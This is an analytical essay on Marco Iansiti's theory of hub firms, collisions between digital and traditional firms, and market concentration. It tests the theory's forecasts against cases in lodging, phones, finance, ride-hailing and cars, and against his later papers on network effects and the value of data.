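# Marco Iansiti on AI-driven firms, hub firms and the concentration of market power

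## Iansiti's theory of why digital markets concentrate

Marco Iansiti is a professor at Harvard Business School who studies how software, data and artificial intelligence change how companies operate and compete. He trained as a physicist and received his doctorate from Harvard in 1988, with a thesis on low-temperature electronics, before moving into management research. He is also cofounder and chairman of Keystone, a strategy and economics consultancy. He and its staff have advised Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Intel and others, including some of the companies his theory describes.

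Iansiti developed his theory of why digital markets concentrate with Karim Lakhani, a colleague at Harvard Business School. Iansiti and Lakhani (2017) argued in *Managing Our Hub Economy* that a handful of "hub firms" (Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent) were capturing a growing share of the value the economy produces. A hub firm controls connections that many other firms need to reach their customers, such as an app store or a marketplace. In 2020 they set out their account of how such firms beat older ones, first in *Competing in the Age of AI* (Iansiti and Lakhani, 2020), a book for managers, and then in a shorter MIT Sloan Management Review article, *From Disruption to Collision*. "Collision" is their word for competition between a firm run on software and data and a traditional firm serving the same need.

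### How a collision works

Every firm has an operating model, the assets and processes it uses to deliver what it promises its customers. In a department store these include the sales staff, the buyers who choose the stock and the managers who supervise both. Growth helps such a store up to a point. Iansiti and Lakhani argue in the book's opening chapter that further growth then makes the store too complex to run as well as before, so queues lengthen, new employees need training, costs rise and service gets worse.

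A collision starts when a competitor puts software on the critical path, the chain of tasks that has to finish before the customer gets the service. One of the book's main illustrations is Amazon's product suggestions, which an algorithm makes using records of what earlier customers bought together. In a shop, an employee makes the suggestions, and people who are good at selling fishing rods aren't usually good at selling baby clothes. People still design Amazon's system and pick oddly shaped items off warehouse shelves, but nobody has to act between the customer's click and the suggestion.

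Taking people off that path loosens three limits on the firm. The limit on scale loosens because serving one more customer costs almost nothing and requires no hiring or coordination. The limit on scope, meaning the variety of things a firm can offer, loosens because Amazon, for example, can use what it learns about someone's taste in books to suggest films or clothes. The limit on learning loosens because every purchase adds data that improves the algorithm, and the better service brings in more purchases. Economists call this loop a learning effect or data network effect. None of this requires advanced AI. Iansiti and Lakhani thought software that sets a price or ranks a list was already enough to change how firms work.

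The book's central figure plots the value a firm delivers against its number of users. The traditional firm's curve climbs early and then flattens. The digital firm's curve starts lower but keeps rising, and the collision is the point where it overtakes the other. Past that point, the traditional firm finds it increasingly hard to sustain a profitable offering because its customers can get more elsewhere. The axes carry no units, so the figure illustrates a hypothesis rather than plotting data. Iansiti and Lakhani accept that the digital curve eventually flattens too, but they think this happens too late to help the traditional firm's managers.

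The traditional firm is still ahead to the left of the crossing, and a digital entrant can run out of money there, as Pets.com did. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Disruption 2020* (2020), which includes the collision article, Iansiti and Lakhani concede that Pets.com met customers' needs no better than ordinary shops did. The economist Joshua Gans, writing in the same collection, describes the related failure of Webvan, an online grocer that took orders through a website and planned to bypass supermarkets. Delivery required expensive distribution centres, and the company went bankrupt in 2001 without reaching the volume that would have paid for them. So putting software on the critical path bends the curve upward only where software takes over the tasks that hold the firm back, such as moving groceries in Webvan's case.

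### Collision and disruption

Collision resembles disruption, the better-known theory of Clayton Christensen, who also taught at Harvard Business School. In a disruption, the incumbent improves its product for its most demanding and profitable customers and neglects others. A smaller company with fewer resources starts by selling to the neglected customers. Its product is worse by the standards of the incumbent's main customers but good enough for everyone else, and it improves until the main customers switch too. The incumbent reacts late because it has organised itself around its existing customers and product.

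In a collision, the entrant is a new kind of company, but it targets a need that the incumbent already serves, and often the same customers. Uber's passengers, for example, might otherwise have hailed a taxi. Iansiti and Lakhani warn that spinning off an online business or opening a laboratory in Silicon Valley won't save an incumbent in a collision, because the weakness lies in its core operations, which it has to rebuild.

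The two ideas are hard to tell apart in practice. Gans calls Amazon "a disrupter by choice" and says that Netflix disrupted the video-rental chain Blockbuster, while Iansiti and Lakhani use both companies as examples of collision. But the theories differ on which customers leave first. An incumbent facing disruption should lose its neglected customers early and its best ones late. In a collision, ordinary customers should leave in large numbers once the entrant is large enough, and a strong position at the top of the market offers the incumbent little protection.

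### From collision to concentration

A collision explains why a traditional firm loses to a digital one, but not why only a few digital firms win. To explain that, Iansiti and Lakhani relied in 2017 on three principles: Moore's law, Metcalfe's law and a finding about how networks grow that they credit to the physicist Albert-László Barabási.

Moore's law holds that computer processing power doubles roughly every two years, a 32-fold increase over a decade. In Iansiti's theory, this growth keeps making software a cheaper substitute for human work. Nearly every industry uses computers, so collision could happen in nearly any of them.

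Metcalfe's law concerns network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more users or suppliers join. Iansiti and Lakhani state the law loosely, as value rising with the number of users. The usual version counts the possible links between users, which for n users is n(n − 1)/2. Ten users can form 45 links and a hundred can form 4,950, so ten times the users means 110 times the links. A newcomer to a network of n users adds n possible links. If value is proportional to the number of links, each new user therefore adds more value than the one before, which means the network has increasing returns to scale.

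Most people care about only a few of the links open to them, so a network's value probably grows more slowly than the number of possible links. In the notes to *Competing in the Age of AI*, Iansiti and Lakhani give more cautious formulas, in which value grows as n to some power above 1, or as n log n, where n is the number of users. If value follows the number of possible links, the millionth user adds about 10,000 times as much value as the hundredth. Under n log n, the millionth user adds only about 2.6 times as much. Returns increase in both cases, but a small rival has far better prospects under n log n.

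Barabási showed that a growing network tends to produce hubs, because new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. In the standard model, if a node has k links and the link counts of all nodes add up to K, the chance that the next link goes to that node is k/K. If K is 1,000, a node with 50 links has a 5 percent chance of getting the next link, and a node with two links has a 0.2 percent chance.

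The argument for concentration combines the three. Cheap computing moves an industry's transactions onto digital networks. A larger network is worth more to each user, so newcomers choose it, which makes it larger still. Eventually the market tips, moving from many competitors to one or a few. The article's example is an advertising platform, where more users attract more advertisers, and more ads allow better targeting, which makes each ad worth more. In a traditional business, by contrast, a firm that is already big enough to be efficient gains no particular advantage from further customers, so several competitors can coexist.

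Barabási's model supports the prediction of a single winner less strongly than it seems to. In the standard version, each newcomer brings a fixed number of links, and the oldest node's total grows roughly with the square root of the number of newcomers. The oldest node therefore takes part in about a tenth of all links after 100 arrivals but only about a hundredth after 10,000, though it still has far more links than a typical node. For one hub to keep a large share permanently, newcomers have to favour the leader more than in proportion to its links. Strong network effects could make them do so, but then those effects mainly explain the concentration, and Barabási's rule adds little.

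Iansiti and Lakhani also claimed in 2017 that tipping can spread from one market to another, which they call a "digital domino effect". A hub that has won one industry can bring its users, data and connections, already at scale, into the next. Firms there that used to compete on products then compete for a place on the hub's network. This extends the hub's competitive bottleneck, a point of access to customers that one firm controls and others must pass through. Iansiti and Lakhani thought that music had already tipped to Apple, Google and Spotify, that cars were a likely next case, and that health care, industrial products and agriculture might follow. They did not think anyone could reverse the trend, but they hoped hub firms would look after the companies that depend on them, a policy that Iansiti elsewhere calls a keystone strategy.

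### What makes a hub strong or weak

By 2020 the argument had become more conditional. Chapter 6 of the book contains a checklist for judging how much value a particular hub can create and keep, and it draws heavily on a 2019 article by Iansiti and Feng Zhu, another Harvard Business School professor. Keystone's *Why Some Platforms Thrive And Others Don't*, a summary of that article, opens with the observation that scale does not guarantee success. A digital platform's challengers can add customers as cheaply as the platform can.

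| Property | What it means | Effect on the hub | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Each user gets more value as more users or suppliers join | Strengthens | Shoppers attract sellers to Amazon's marketplace, and sellers attract shoppers |
| Learning effects | Use produces data that improves the product | Strengthens | Amazon's recommendations |
| Network bridging | The hub uses its position in one network to enter or connect another | Strengthens | Alibaba linked its payment service, Alipay, to its shopping sites |
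| Network clustering | Users have links mainly within small groups or places | Weakens | Riders in one city need drivers in that city |
| Multihoming | Users or suppliers work with several competing platforms at once | Weakens | Developers write the same app for iOS and Android |
| Disintermediation | Users bypass the platform and deal with each other directly | Weakens | A household finds a cleaner through the platform Homejoy, then hires the cleaner privately |

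Most of these examples come from *Why some platforms thrive and others don't*, in which Martin, an accounting professor, summarizes the 2019 article. He also describes how platforms try to keep business from going elsewhere. Some forbid deals outside the platform or stop users from exchanging contact details. Others give users a reason to stay by offering insurance or help in settling disputes. Amazon stores and ships goods for independent sellers, and discourages multihoming by charging them more when an order comes from outside its own marketplace.

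Clustering most weakens simple arguments from size, as a small calculation shows. If any of a platform's 100 users might want to deal with any other, there are 4,950 possible links between them. A rival that signs up ten of them can offer only 45 links, under 1 percent of the total, and each person who switches goes from 99 possible partners to nine. If the same 100 users instead fall into ten separate groups of ten, like riders and drivers in ten towns, each group has 45 links and the whole platform has 450. A rival that signs up one complete group gives its members all the links they had before, and can then move to the next town. The incumbent still has 90 users to the rival's ten, but 80 of them live outside that next town and are of no use to anyone in it.

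Links between groups don't always protect an incumbent. Iansiti and Zhu (2018), in *Network Structures and Entry into Platform Markets*, modelled a platform that serves several markets and faces an entrant in one of them. In the model, the more buyers travelled between markets, the less inclined the incumbent was to fight the entrant.

### How much an advantage in data is worth

In the learning loop, more data improves the product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. A note to the collision article in MIT Sloan Management Review gives the rule of thumb that an algorithm's precision grows with the square root of the number of data points, which suggests that the loop produces slower growth than the runaway growth of network effects.

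In the simplest case, a firm wants to estimate the share of customers who will accept an offer, and the true share is near one half. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of observations. It is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 observations and 0.05 points with 1,000,000, an improvement of 0.45 points. Increasing the data another hundredfold, to 100 million observations, lowers it to 0.005 points, an improvement of only 0.045. The second step takes 100 times as many new observations as the first and reduces the error by a tenth as much. A rival with 1 percent of the leader's data is therefore at a real disadvantage when the leader has a million observations, but at a trivial one when the leader has 100 million.

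A chart from Baidu's research group that Iansiti and Lakhani reproduce in chapter 6 suggests even slower gains for language models of the late 2010s. Prediction error fell in proportion to the amount of training text raised to the power −0.066. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the error by about 26 percent, compared with 90 percent under the square-root rule. Halving the error takes roughly 36,000 times as much text. The caption's claim that error "decreases significantly with more data" is fair over the range shown, but on a curve of this shape the leader gains less and less from each additional word.

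Because the gains from data diminish, increasing returns have to come from something else as well. One possible source is customers who all switch for a very small difference in quality, which turns a slight lead in accuracy into a large lead in sales. Another is personalisation. A firm that wants separate estimates for 10,000 kinds of customer has to divide its 100 million observations among them, which leaves 10,000 for each and raises the standard error back to 0.5 points. Large data sets stay useful for longer in such a business, at least until finer distinctions between customers stop mattering. The third possible source is a genuine network effect alongside the learning effect, and the book and the article rely on this one.

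YouTube and Netflix both run on software, data and AI, but YouTube has stronger network effects. It collects its videos from a huge number of small creators, who attract viewers, who attract more creators, and it dominates video sharing. Netflix gets its programmes from a limited set of professional studios. Iansiti and Lakhani credited Netflix with important advantages in data and learning, but in 2020 they still expected premium streaming to stay highly competitive, with Hulu, Amazon and Apple all in the market. By their account, learning effects without strong network effects had not tipped the market towards one firm.

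The platform economist Andrei Hagiu goes further and calls naturally strong data feedback loops rare. He finds them in Google search, Google Maps and Spotify, where use clearly signals what people value and the learning is fully automated. He lists credit scoring among the naturally weak loops, which is awkward for a book that presents automated lending as a model of the AI-driven firm. But he allows that good design can strengthen a weak loop.

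### Connections and the power to charge

The hub argument also moves quickly from a firm being well connected to its profiting from those connections. Telephone companies connect nearly everyone, but messaging apps running over their networks took business away from them, as Iansiti and Lakhani themselves point out. Linux, the open-source operating system, underlies much of the world's cloud computing, but anyone may copy it, so no owner can charge for access to it.

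A hub can charge suppliers for access when they have no other route to the same customers, so the checklist counts "no (or single-sided) multihoming" as a strength. If app developers write for both major phone systems but each consumer carries one phone, only the developers are multihoming. A developer who wants to reach iPhone owners still has to go through Apple, and Apple can charge for that access. If consumers multihome as well, as passengers do when they compare prices in two ride-hailing apps, a supplier can reach the same person through either platform, and a platform that raises its fees risks losing business to the other.

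In every new industry, the domino effect depends on the hub having customers whom existing firms can't reach without it. The users and data it brings from elsewhere may make entry inexpensive, but it also needs those customers to take a large share of the profits. Carmakers, banks and hospitals already have customers of their own when a hub arrives.

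## Case evidence from lodging, phones, finance, ride-hailing and cars

Iansiti and Lakhani built their theory mainly from company histories. Some of the collisions they described had already ended, such as the one that destroyed Nokia's phone business. Others were still under way in 2017 or 2020, so they had to guess the outcomes, and most of those guesses can now be checked.

### Lodging

The collision article in MIT Sloan Management Review opens with Airbnb, a website where people rent out homes and rooms. Iansiti and Lakhani wrote that it had more than 7 million rooms, six times the capacity of the hotel company Marriott. In their book, they gave Airbnb 4.5 million rooms and three times Marriott's capacity. Neither ratio deserves much weight, because the first implies that Marriott had about 1.2 million rooms and the second implies 1.5 million.

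Marriott (2026) reported nearly 1,814,000 rooms at the end of June 2026 and added about 20,000 over the summer. Airbnb has over 9 million active listings, according to Morningstar's *Airbnb Inc*. That is about five times Marriott's room count, so Airbnb's lead is no larger than the article's figure. But listings and rooms aren't directly comparable, because a listing can be a whole house and its owner may offer it for only a few weeks a year.

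Nights booked are a better measure than capacity. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbnb Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customers booked 155 million nights and seats (places on tours and other activities) in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 17 per listing in a quarter of 92 days. Marriott had about 169 million room nights to sell in the same quarter. If guests filled 70 percent of them, Marriott sold about 118 million, and Airbnb's fivefold lead in capacity shrinks to roughly a third in nights.

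Airbnb earned $1.89 billion in the third quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *Airbnb, Inc. Profit Advances In Q3* (2026), while Marriott (2026) earned $794 million. Summer is Airbnb's strongest season, though, and for all of 2024 their profits were close, at about $2.6 billion and $2.4 billion. Iansiti and Lakhani wrote in 2020 that hotel companies' profits were moving to the software layer and that Marriott was in the fight of its life. Marriott's quarterly profit has since risen 9 percent year over year, and it has a record 634,000 rooms in development.

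Part of the explanation is that Marriott differs from the company they described. They wrote that Marriott and Hilton "own and manage" their properties, but other people own nearly all of Marriott's buildings. Marriott managed or franchised 99 percent of its rooms at the end of 2025, according to Morningstar's *Marriott International Inc*. It earns fees for its brands, its booking system and a loyalty scheme with 309 million members. Marriott calls this model "fee-driven, asset-light" in its *2025 Annual Report*, and the model dates back to 1993, when the company split off most of its real estate. So Marriott had removed much of the limit on its own growth long before Airbnb existed, and without AI.

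The best measurement of Airbnb's effect on hotels comes from a paper by the economists Chiara Farronato and Andrey Fradkin, which Iansiti and Lakhani cited as a working paper in the notes to the collision article. The published version, *The Welfare Effects of Peer Entry* (2022), fitted a model of competition between hotels and Airbnb hosts to data from major US cities. Hotels have a fixed number of rooms, while hosts can decide week by week whether to let theirs. The economists used the model to estimate what travellers would have paid, and where they would have stayed, without Airbnb.

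Farronato and Fradkin found that Airbnb lowered hotels' revenue by 1.6 percent and their variable profits by up to 2.8 percent in 2014, according to Matsumura's (2025) summary, *Farronato & Fradkin (2022, AER)*. Travellers gained $305 million, or about $70 for each night they booked on Airbnb, and hosts gained $112 million. The gains were concentrated where and when hotels were nearly full, such as in New York on New Year's Eve. Hosts offered more rooms at those times, which kept hotel prices down. In the data, Airbnb therefore served largely as overflow capacity, and hotels mainly lost the chance to charge very high prices on their busiest nights.

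The 2014 figures imply only about 4.4 million Airbnb nights in the cities studied, so they may describe an early stage, before the digital firm's value curve crosses the hotels' curve. They can't rule out a much larger effect later. *The Welfare Effects of Peer Entry in the Accommodation Market* (Farronato and Fradkin, 2018) discloses that Fradkin had worked for Airbnb and held its stock.

### Phones and Windows

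Phones are the strongest case for the theory. In November 2007 Forbes put Nokia on its cover and asked whether anyone could catch it. Nokia tailored each phone's software to a particular market and used several operating systems. Developers had to rework an app by hand for almost every model, so Nokia's app store never attracted enough apps. Apple and Google each offered developers one consistent system. More apps attracted more users, who attracted more developers, and within about five years Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft for around $7 billion, less than a tenth of its 2007 value. Nokia lost even though it spent 8 to 15 percent of its revenue on research and development in those years and had introduced many smartphone features before Apple did.

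The market, however, settled on two systems. Iansiti and Lakhani expected Google's Android to win in the end, and said it already ran on more than 85 percent of smartphones. By 2025 Android ran on roughly 70 percent of the phones in use, and Apple's iOS on nearly all the rest. Hardware has also kept more of the profit than they suggested when they wrote that virtually all of it had moved to software. Apple took in about $210 billion from iPhones in its 2025 financial year, half its revenue. It can charge a high price for the iPhone because no other company may sell a phone that runs iOS.

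The book is less convincing about whether developers or consumers pay. Iansiti and Lakhani argued that most developers write for both systems, which makes it hard for Apple and Google to make money from developers, so they profit from consumers instead. But a competitive bottleneck should make it easier to charge developers, and Apple and Google have charged them commissions of up to 30 percent on many app sales.

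Microsoft is a difficult case for the domino effect, the claim that a hub can carry its advantage from one market into the next. It dominated personal computers and had money, developers and business customers, yet its phone operating system failed. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner’s Curse* recounts that Android and iOS were already dividing the world market between them while Microsoft was buying Nokia.

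Windows is also the book's own counterexample to permanent dominance. At its peak, it ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers, and about six million developers wrote programs for it. Economists had good reason to think the position secure, because a rival needed a comparable number of developers. Then programs moved to the web, where they worked on any computer with a browser, and Mac shipments rose more than fivefold during the mid-2000s. Users no longer needed the Windows developer network as much, so rivals could compete with Microsoft without rebuilding it.

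Microsoft survived that, and most desktop computers still run Windows. The technology analyst Benedict Evans compares the web's effect on Microsoft with the personal computer's earlier effect on IBM. New companies and investment went elsewhere, while IBM's mainframe business stayed good for a long time. A hub can apparently keep its original market for decades and still lose its power over the industry around it.

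### Finance

Ant Financial, now Ant Group, grew out of Alipay, the payment service of the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. In 2017 Iansiti and Lakhani described it as a hub with more than half a billion users that was reorganising a good part of Chinese finance around itself. Ant decided whom to lend to using Alibaba's records of what people bought and how much merchants sold, and its default rates were very low. Consumers spent their loans on Alibaba's sites and merchants used theirs to buy inventory, which produced more sales and more records.

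But Ant depended on money from the banks it was supposed to be overwhelming. According to its 2020 prospectus, it had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of outstanding credit, around 98 percent of it funded by partner banks or by investors who had bought the loans. Ant found the customers, assessed their credit and collected fees, but carried little of the risk, so its lending could grow almost as cheaply as software.

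Chinese regulators targeted this feature. In November 2020 they stopped Ant's share offering two days before trading was due to begin. The offering would have raised at least $34 billion. Draft rules published that week required online lenders to put up at least 30 percent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Applied to Ant's whole loan book, the rules would have required about 640 billion yuan of its own money instead of about 43 billion. In 2021 the central bank ordered Ant to loosen the connection between Alipay and its loans, move its credit data into a separate licensed company, and become a financial holding company subject to the corresponding capital requirements. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, gave up control in January 2023. That July regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan, and a share buyback valued it at around $79 billion, a quarter of the value expected in 2020.

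Alipay still has more than a billion users, so the network effects survived, but the regulators changed how much Ant could earn from them and how fast its lending could grow. Iansiti and Lakhani warned in 2017 that governments would step in if hubs neglected the firms around them. However, neither their value curves nor their checklist accounts for government intervention, and an analyst who applied the checklist to Ant in 2019 would have found almost nothing but strengths.

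### Ride-hailing

Iansiti and Lakhani applied the checklist most fully to Uber, working through it item by item. Passengers gain nothing from other passengers nearby, who compete with them for cars. Uber's network is clustered by city, and many of its riders and drivers multihome. Uber learned from its data how to set prices and predict demand, but Iansiti and Lakhani doubted that this was enough. They concluded that without massive learning effects the core business would "likely remain unprofitable for the foreseeable future". They placed their hope for Uber in network bridging, which meant using its drivers and riders to enter other businesses, such as food delivery and transport for hospital patients.

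Uber made its first annual operating profit as a public company in 2023, about $1.1 billion. The figure rose to $2.8 billion in 2024 and about $5.6 billion in 2025. Delivery became profitable, as the authors hoped, but in 2024 it earned $2.5 billion while rides earned about $6.5 billion, on Uber's adjusted measure, which leaves out central overheads and pay in shares. Rides had already earned about $2.1 billion on that measure in 2019, the year before the book came out. So the forecast was wrong about Uber's core business as well as the company as a whole.

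The forecast probably failed because Iansiti and Lakhani overestimated how easily rivals could enter and stay. They named Gett, Juno and Via as strong competitors in New York, but by the end of 2021 all three had stopped serving ordinary passengers there. A new firm may need only one city's drivers to match Uber's service in that city, but it still has to pay for the discounts and bonuses that attract them, and Uber can pay for a price war in one city with money from others. One could instead defend the forecast by saying that Uber's learning effects turned out to be massive, but Iansiti and Lakhani never said how large that would have to be, so almost any result could fit the condition.

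They also wrote that profit becomes almost impossible when both sides of a platform use several services, and they applied this to Airbnb and Uber. Airbnb kept about 39 percent of its revenue as profit in the third quarter of 2026. Owners can list a house on several sites and travellers can search them all, but either group may seldom do so. A checklist entry for multihoming would be more useful if it counted how many customers compare prices and how many switch when they find a better one.

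Uber's present difficulty comes from robotaxis, which the checklist doesn't cover well. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Uber was cutting 3,300 jobs, despite double-digit growth, to prepare for them. A company that owns driverless cars doesn't need to recruit drivers, so Uber's network of drivers would offer less protection.

### Cars

In the 2017 article, Iansiti and Lakhani used the car industry as a test case of the domino effect. Americans spend almost an hour a day commuting. If cars drove themselves, they reasoned, access to those passengers could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the United States. They saw Apple and Google, with their maps, apps and advertising, as best placed to collect it. They imagined an advertisement for a shop with a button that would send the car there. Carmakers would supply the vehicle, which would become a commodity.

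Apple worked on a car for about ten years and abandoned the project in February 2024. Its dashboard software, CarPlay, has done better, and both it and Google's Android Auto are now common. But they mostly show the driver's phone on the car's screen, and carmakers decide whether to allow them. General Motors began dropping both from its new electric cars in 2023 and later said it would do the same in other future models. General Motors' replacement runs on Google software, including Google's maps and voice assistant. The company therefore still depends on a hub, but it chose Google as its supplier and kept its own relationship with the driver.

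The forecast has come closest to happening with Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. At an assumed $20 a ride, that is about $520 million a year. Iansiti and Lakhani wrote in the book that Waymo could one day earn hundreds of billions of dollars. To earn even $100 billion a year at the same price, it would need about 96 million rides a week, roughly 190 times the November figure.

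Waymo could grow very fast and still not follow the pattern the authors described. It sells rides, not passengers' attention. It has to buy, charge, clean and repair a car for every few dozen rides a day, so the cost of serving one more customer isn't close to zero. It also has to open city by city, which is a weakness on the checklist. Its strength would have to come from learning, and the authors argued that driverless cars need so much varied data that rivals would struggle to catch up. But several companies, including Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and Baidu, have already put driverless cars on the road.

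Carmakers' most serious new competitors have been other carmakers. BYD, a Chinese company that makes its own batteries, passed Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. Price wars in China fit the forecast that cars would become commodities, but cheap manufacturing caused the price wars, and the profit carmakers lost did not go to Apple and Google.

### Advice to firms that are not hubs

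Iansiti and Lakhani expected that most companies would never become hubs, and they suggested four ways to resist the firms that did. A company could try to become a hub itself, support a rival to the leading hub, sell through several hubs at once, or act together with other companies.

Their classic example of becoming a hub was General Electric, which had built Predix, a software platform that collected data from machines such as jet engines and turbines. GE hoped other manufacturers would use it too. By the time the article appeared, GE had given up building its own data centres for Predix and was turning to Amazon and Microsoft for them. It cut the project back in 2018, and the rest of its software business later went to GE Vernova, its energy company. The checklist would have given GE some warning. Data from a jet engine is little help in understanding a wind turbine, so the learning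 was clustered by type of machine, and GE's competitors had good reason not to hand over their data.

The article's example of supporting a rival hub was Deutsche Telekom, which worked with Microsoft's cloud service instead of Amazon's. Deutsche Telekom acted as guardian of customers' data in a German version of the service. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for that version in 2018 and closed it in 2021. Even if the partnership had succeeded, it would have strengthened Microsoft, which was already on the article's list of eight hubs. The strategy can give customers a choice between hubs, but it does little to help firms that want to avoid depending on any hub.

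Selling through several hubs has worked better, within limits. Sonos makes wireless speakers that play music from almost every major service, so no single service can cut it off from its customers. But this did not protect its inventions, and in 2020 Sonos sued Google, accusing it of copying speaker technology it had seen while the two were partners.

BMW, Audi and Daimler jointly bought the mapping company Here from Nokia in 2015 for about €2.8 billion so that they wouldn't have to rely on Google for maps. Here has since taken on more shareholders and supplies many carmakers, but several others, including Volvo, Renault and General Motors, have put Google's maps in their cars. In 2025 Here itself agreed to spend $1 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud services. Joint action secured the owners an alternative supplier, which probably helps them bargain, but it didn't keep the hub firms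 out of the car.

Joint action also helped to produce Firefox, the open-source browser that Iansiti and Lakhani credited with breaking Microsoft's hold on access to the web. Google's Chrome later became far more popular. Firefox has only a few percent of the market and gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be its default search engine. Linux has stayed more independent, perhaps because many large companies pay people to work on it.

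### What company cases can show

Nokia's collapse shows that the mechanism can operate, but a few such cases can't show how often it does. Suppose digital firms entered 200 industries and overwhelmed the older firms in 20 of them. An author could write accurate histories of ten of those 20, and the histories would read the same if the digital firms had won in 180.

Iansiti and Lakhani drew on research in hundreds of firms, according to their publisher. They discussed failures, including Pets.com, Napster and Homejoy, but explained each one after it had happened. Their checklist has seven properties with no weights, so it's usually possible to find one that fits the outcome. For example, they could have cited Uber's clustered network if it had gone bankrupt, and can now cite its learning effects to explain its profits.

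Their forecasts are a fairer test, because nobody could have chosen them for their results. The forecasts did poorly on Uber's core business and on GE, and hotels and carmakers have kept more of their profits than the authors expected. There are only a handful of forecasts, and some had no deadline, so Waymo could still prove the authors right about cars. A better estimate would require listing the industries that digital firms had entered by a certain date, before anyone knew the outcomes, and later counting how many tipped.

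## Measured evidence on network effects and data advantages

In two Harvard working papers from 2021, Iansiti argued that having the most users or the most data does not guarantee a firm's success in a digital market. Many politicians and regulators were moving towards the opposite view. Investigators for the US House Judiciary Committee had claimed that network effects and high switching costs entrenched Facebook, and a British government review had called incumbents' data a significant barrier to new firms.

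Keystone, Iansiti's consultancy, summarises the first paper in its *Assessing the Strength of Network Effects in Social Network Platforms* (2021). Iansiti argues that Facebook's network effects may be weaker than its total size suggests, because it consists of many small, largely separate clusters of friends that a competitor can win over one at a time. He also says that people commonly use several social networks at once, and he treats the success of Snapchat and TikTok as compelling evidence of competition.

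Snapchat fits the argument about clusters fairly well, since it spread among groups of young friends. TikTok fits it less well because it mostly shows people videos by strangers, so it didn't need to win over anyone's friends first. Its success shows that a rival can take users' time away from Facebook, but is weak evidence about whether one could replace Facebook as a way of keeping in touch.

Real clusters also overlap. Suppose someone has nine friends from school and nine from work, and the school group moves to a new network. That person finds only half of their friends there and will probably keep both accounts, so the new network gains a user without the incumbent losing one.

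### Four questions about data

The second paper, *The Value of Data and Its Impact on Competition*, appeared in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (2021), an issue on whether governments should split up large companies. Iansiti proposes judging a firm's data by four properties:

- Quality: whether the data are usable, accurate, relevant and still current.
- Scale: how much the product improves as the firm collects more.
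- Scope: whether the firm can combine the data with other data or reuse them for another purpose.
- Uniqueness: whether rivals can get similar data, or learn the same things another way.

Iansiti accepts that data can give a firm a significant advantage when they are exclusive and hard to imitate, but thinks this happens less often than people assume.

Iansiti describes a learning curve with three stages as the amount of data grows. At first an algorithm has too few examples to learn much, so any extra data are very valuable. Then the gains diminish, as in the square-root rule, and finally the curve goes flat. In 2014 a Netflix engineering director showed that the company's recommendation algorithm stopped improving after about 2 million training examples. If each example was one viewing, any serious competitor could collect that many from 200,000 people watching ten programmes each.

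But the 2014 plateau applied to only one algorithm. The same paper reports that Netflix later improved its recommendations by more than 40 percent over an older technique, using newer models that accounted for when people watched. Iansiti also concedes in a footnote that diminishing returns assume a fixed model, and that gains can be closer to linear when engineers keep improving the model and the data together. A large data set may therefore be worth more to a firm that can afford those engineers than the learning curve suggests.

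Data also lose value with age. In *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Iansiti and his coauthors trained models to predict the next word in a text, and found that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text were worth about as much as 50 megabytes of new text. If value keeps halving every seven years, a firm that collects the same amount each year will never hold data more valuable than about ten years of new data. A new rival collecting at the same rate would reach half that limit in seven years.

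The ageing of data weakens the advantage of starting first, but not of having more users today. A firm with nine times as many users can still collect nine times as much fresh data. The companion paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022), accepts that a larger flow of new data can make up for the decay of old data. It advises regulators to consider the flow of new data as well as the existing stock where data lose value quickly.

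The same problem affects Iansiti's discussion of online advertising. He argues that stable facts, such as a person's age or education, are available from many suppliers, while facts about location or intended purchases soon lose their value. Both points seem right, but the companies that run the search engines and shops a person is using are best placed to learn what that person currently wants to buy.

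One piece of his advertising evidence is also weaker than it looks. He cites an experiment with a clothing retailer that tested how precisely researchers could measure the effect of advertisements on sales. Adding demographic data brought essentially no improvement, while removing some purchase records helped. But data that doesn't improve this measurement could still be valuable for choosing whom to show an advertisement, which is a different task.

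The later record of his two company cases is mixed. According to CPI Antitrust Chronicle, Netflix's share of the global streaming market fell from 29 to 20 percent in 2020 as Disney and others entered. Netflix's data didn't keep them out. But losing share did Netflix limited harm because the market was growing, and its subscribers rose from just over 200 million to more than 300 million by the end of 2024.

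Iansiti cited the fall in Waymo's valuation from $175 billion in 2018 to $30 billion in 2020 and the strength of competitors such as Cruise and Argo AI. Argo closed in 2022 and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, while Waymo kept expanding. The valuations reflected investors' expectations, which poorly predicted which companies would last.

Netflix and Waymo both had well-funded challengers in 2021, so neither case was likely to show data keeping rivals out. Web search, where Google has about 90 percent of the world market, would have been a harder test.

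### A change of mind or of emphasis

In 2017, Iansiti and Lakhani saw "unmistakable evidence that a winner-take-all world is emerging". In 2021, Keystone, in its overview of Iansiti's paper, called the winner-take-all description of network effects "inaccurate".

Most of this is a change of emphasis, since clustering and multihoming were already on the checklist in the 2020 book and Iansiti had made similar arguments long before 2017. In *Expert Report of Marco Iansiti* (2007), written for Microsoft in its antitrust case with the US government, he correctly argued that programs running on the web were reducing the importance of Windows. He also called the browser market open and competitive when Microsoft's Internet Explorer still had 84.7 percent of it, down from 96.6 percent in 2002. Google's Chrome later displaced Internet Explorer, so entry was possible, as he had argued, but the market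 stayed concentrated because Chrome took roughly two-thirds of it.

The 2017 and 2021 positions can also both be true, because a few hub firms could take a growing share of the whole economy's value while competing with each other in individual markets. Amazon and Apple, two of Netflix's challengers in the 2021 paper, were on the 2017 list of hubs, as was Waymo's owner, Alphabet. Competition between hubs can hold prices down without spreading power more widely.

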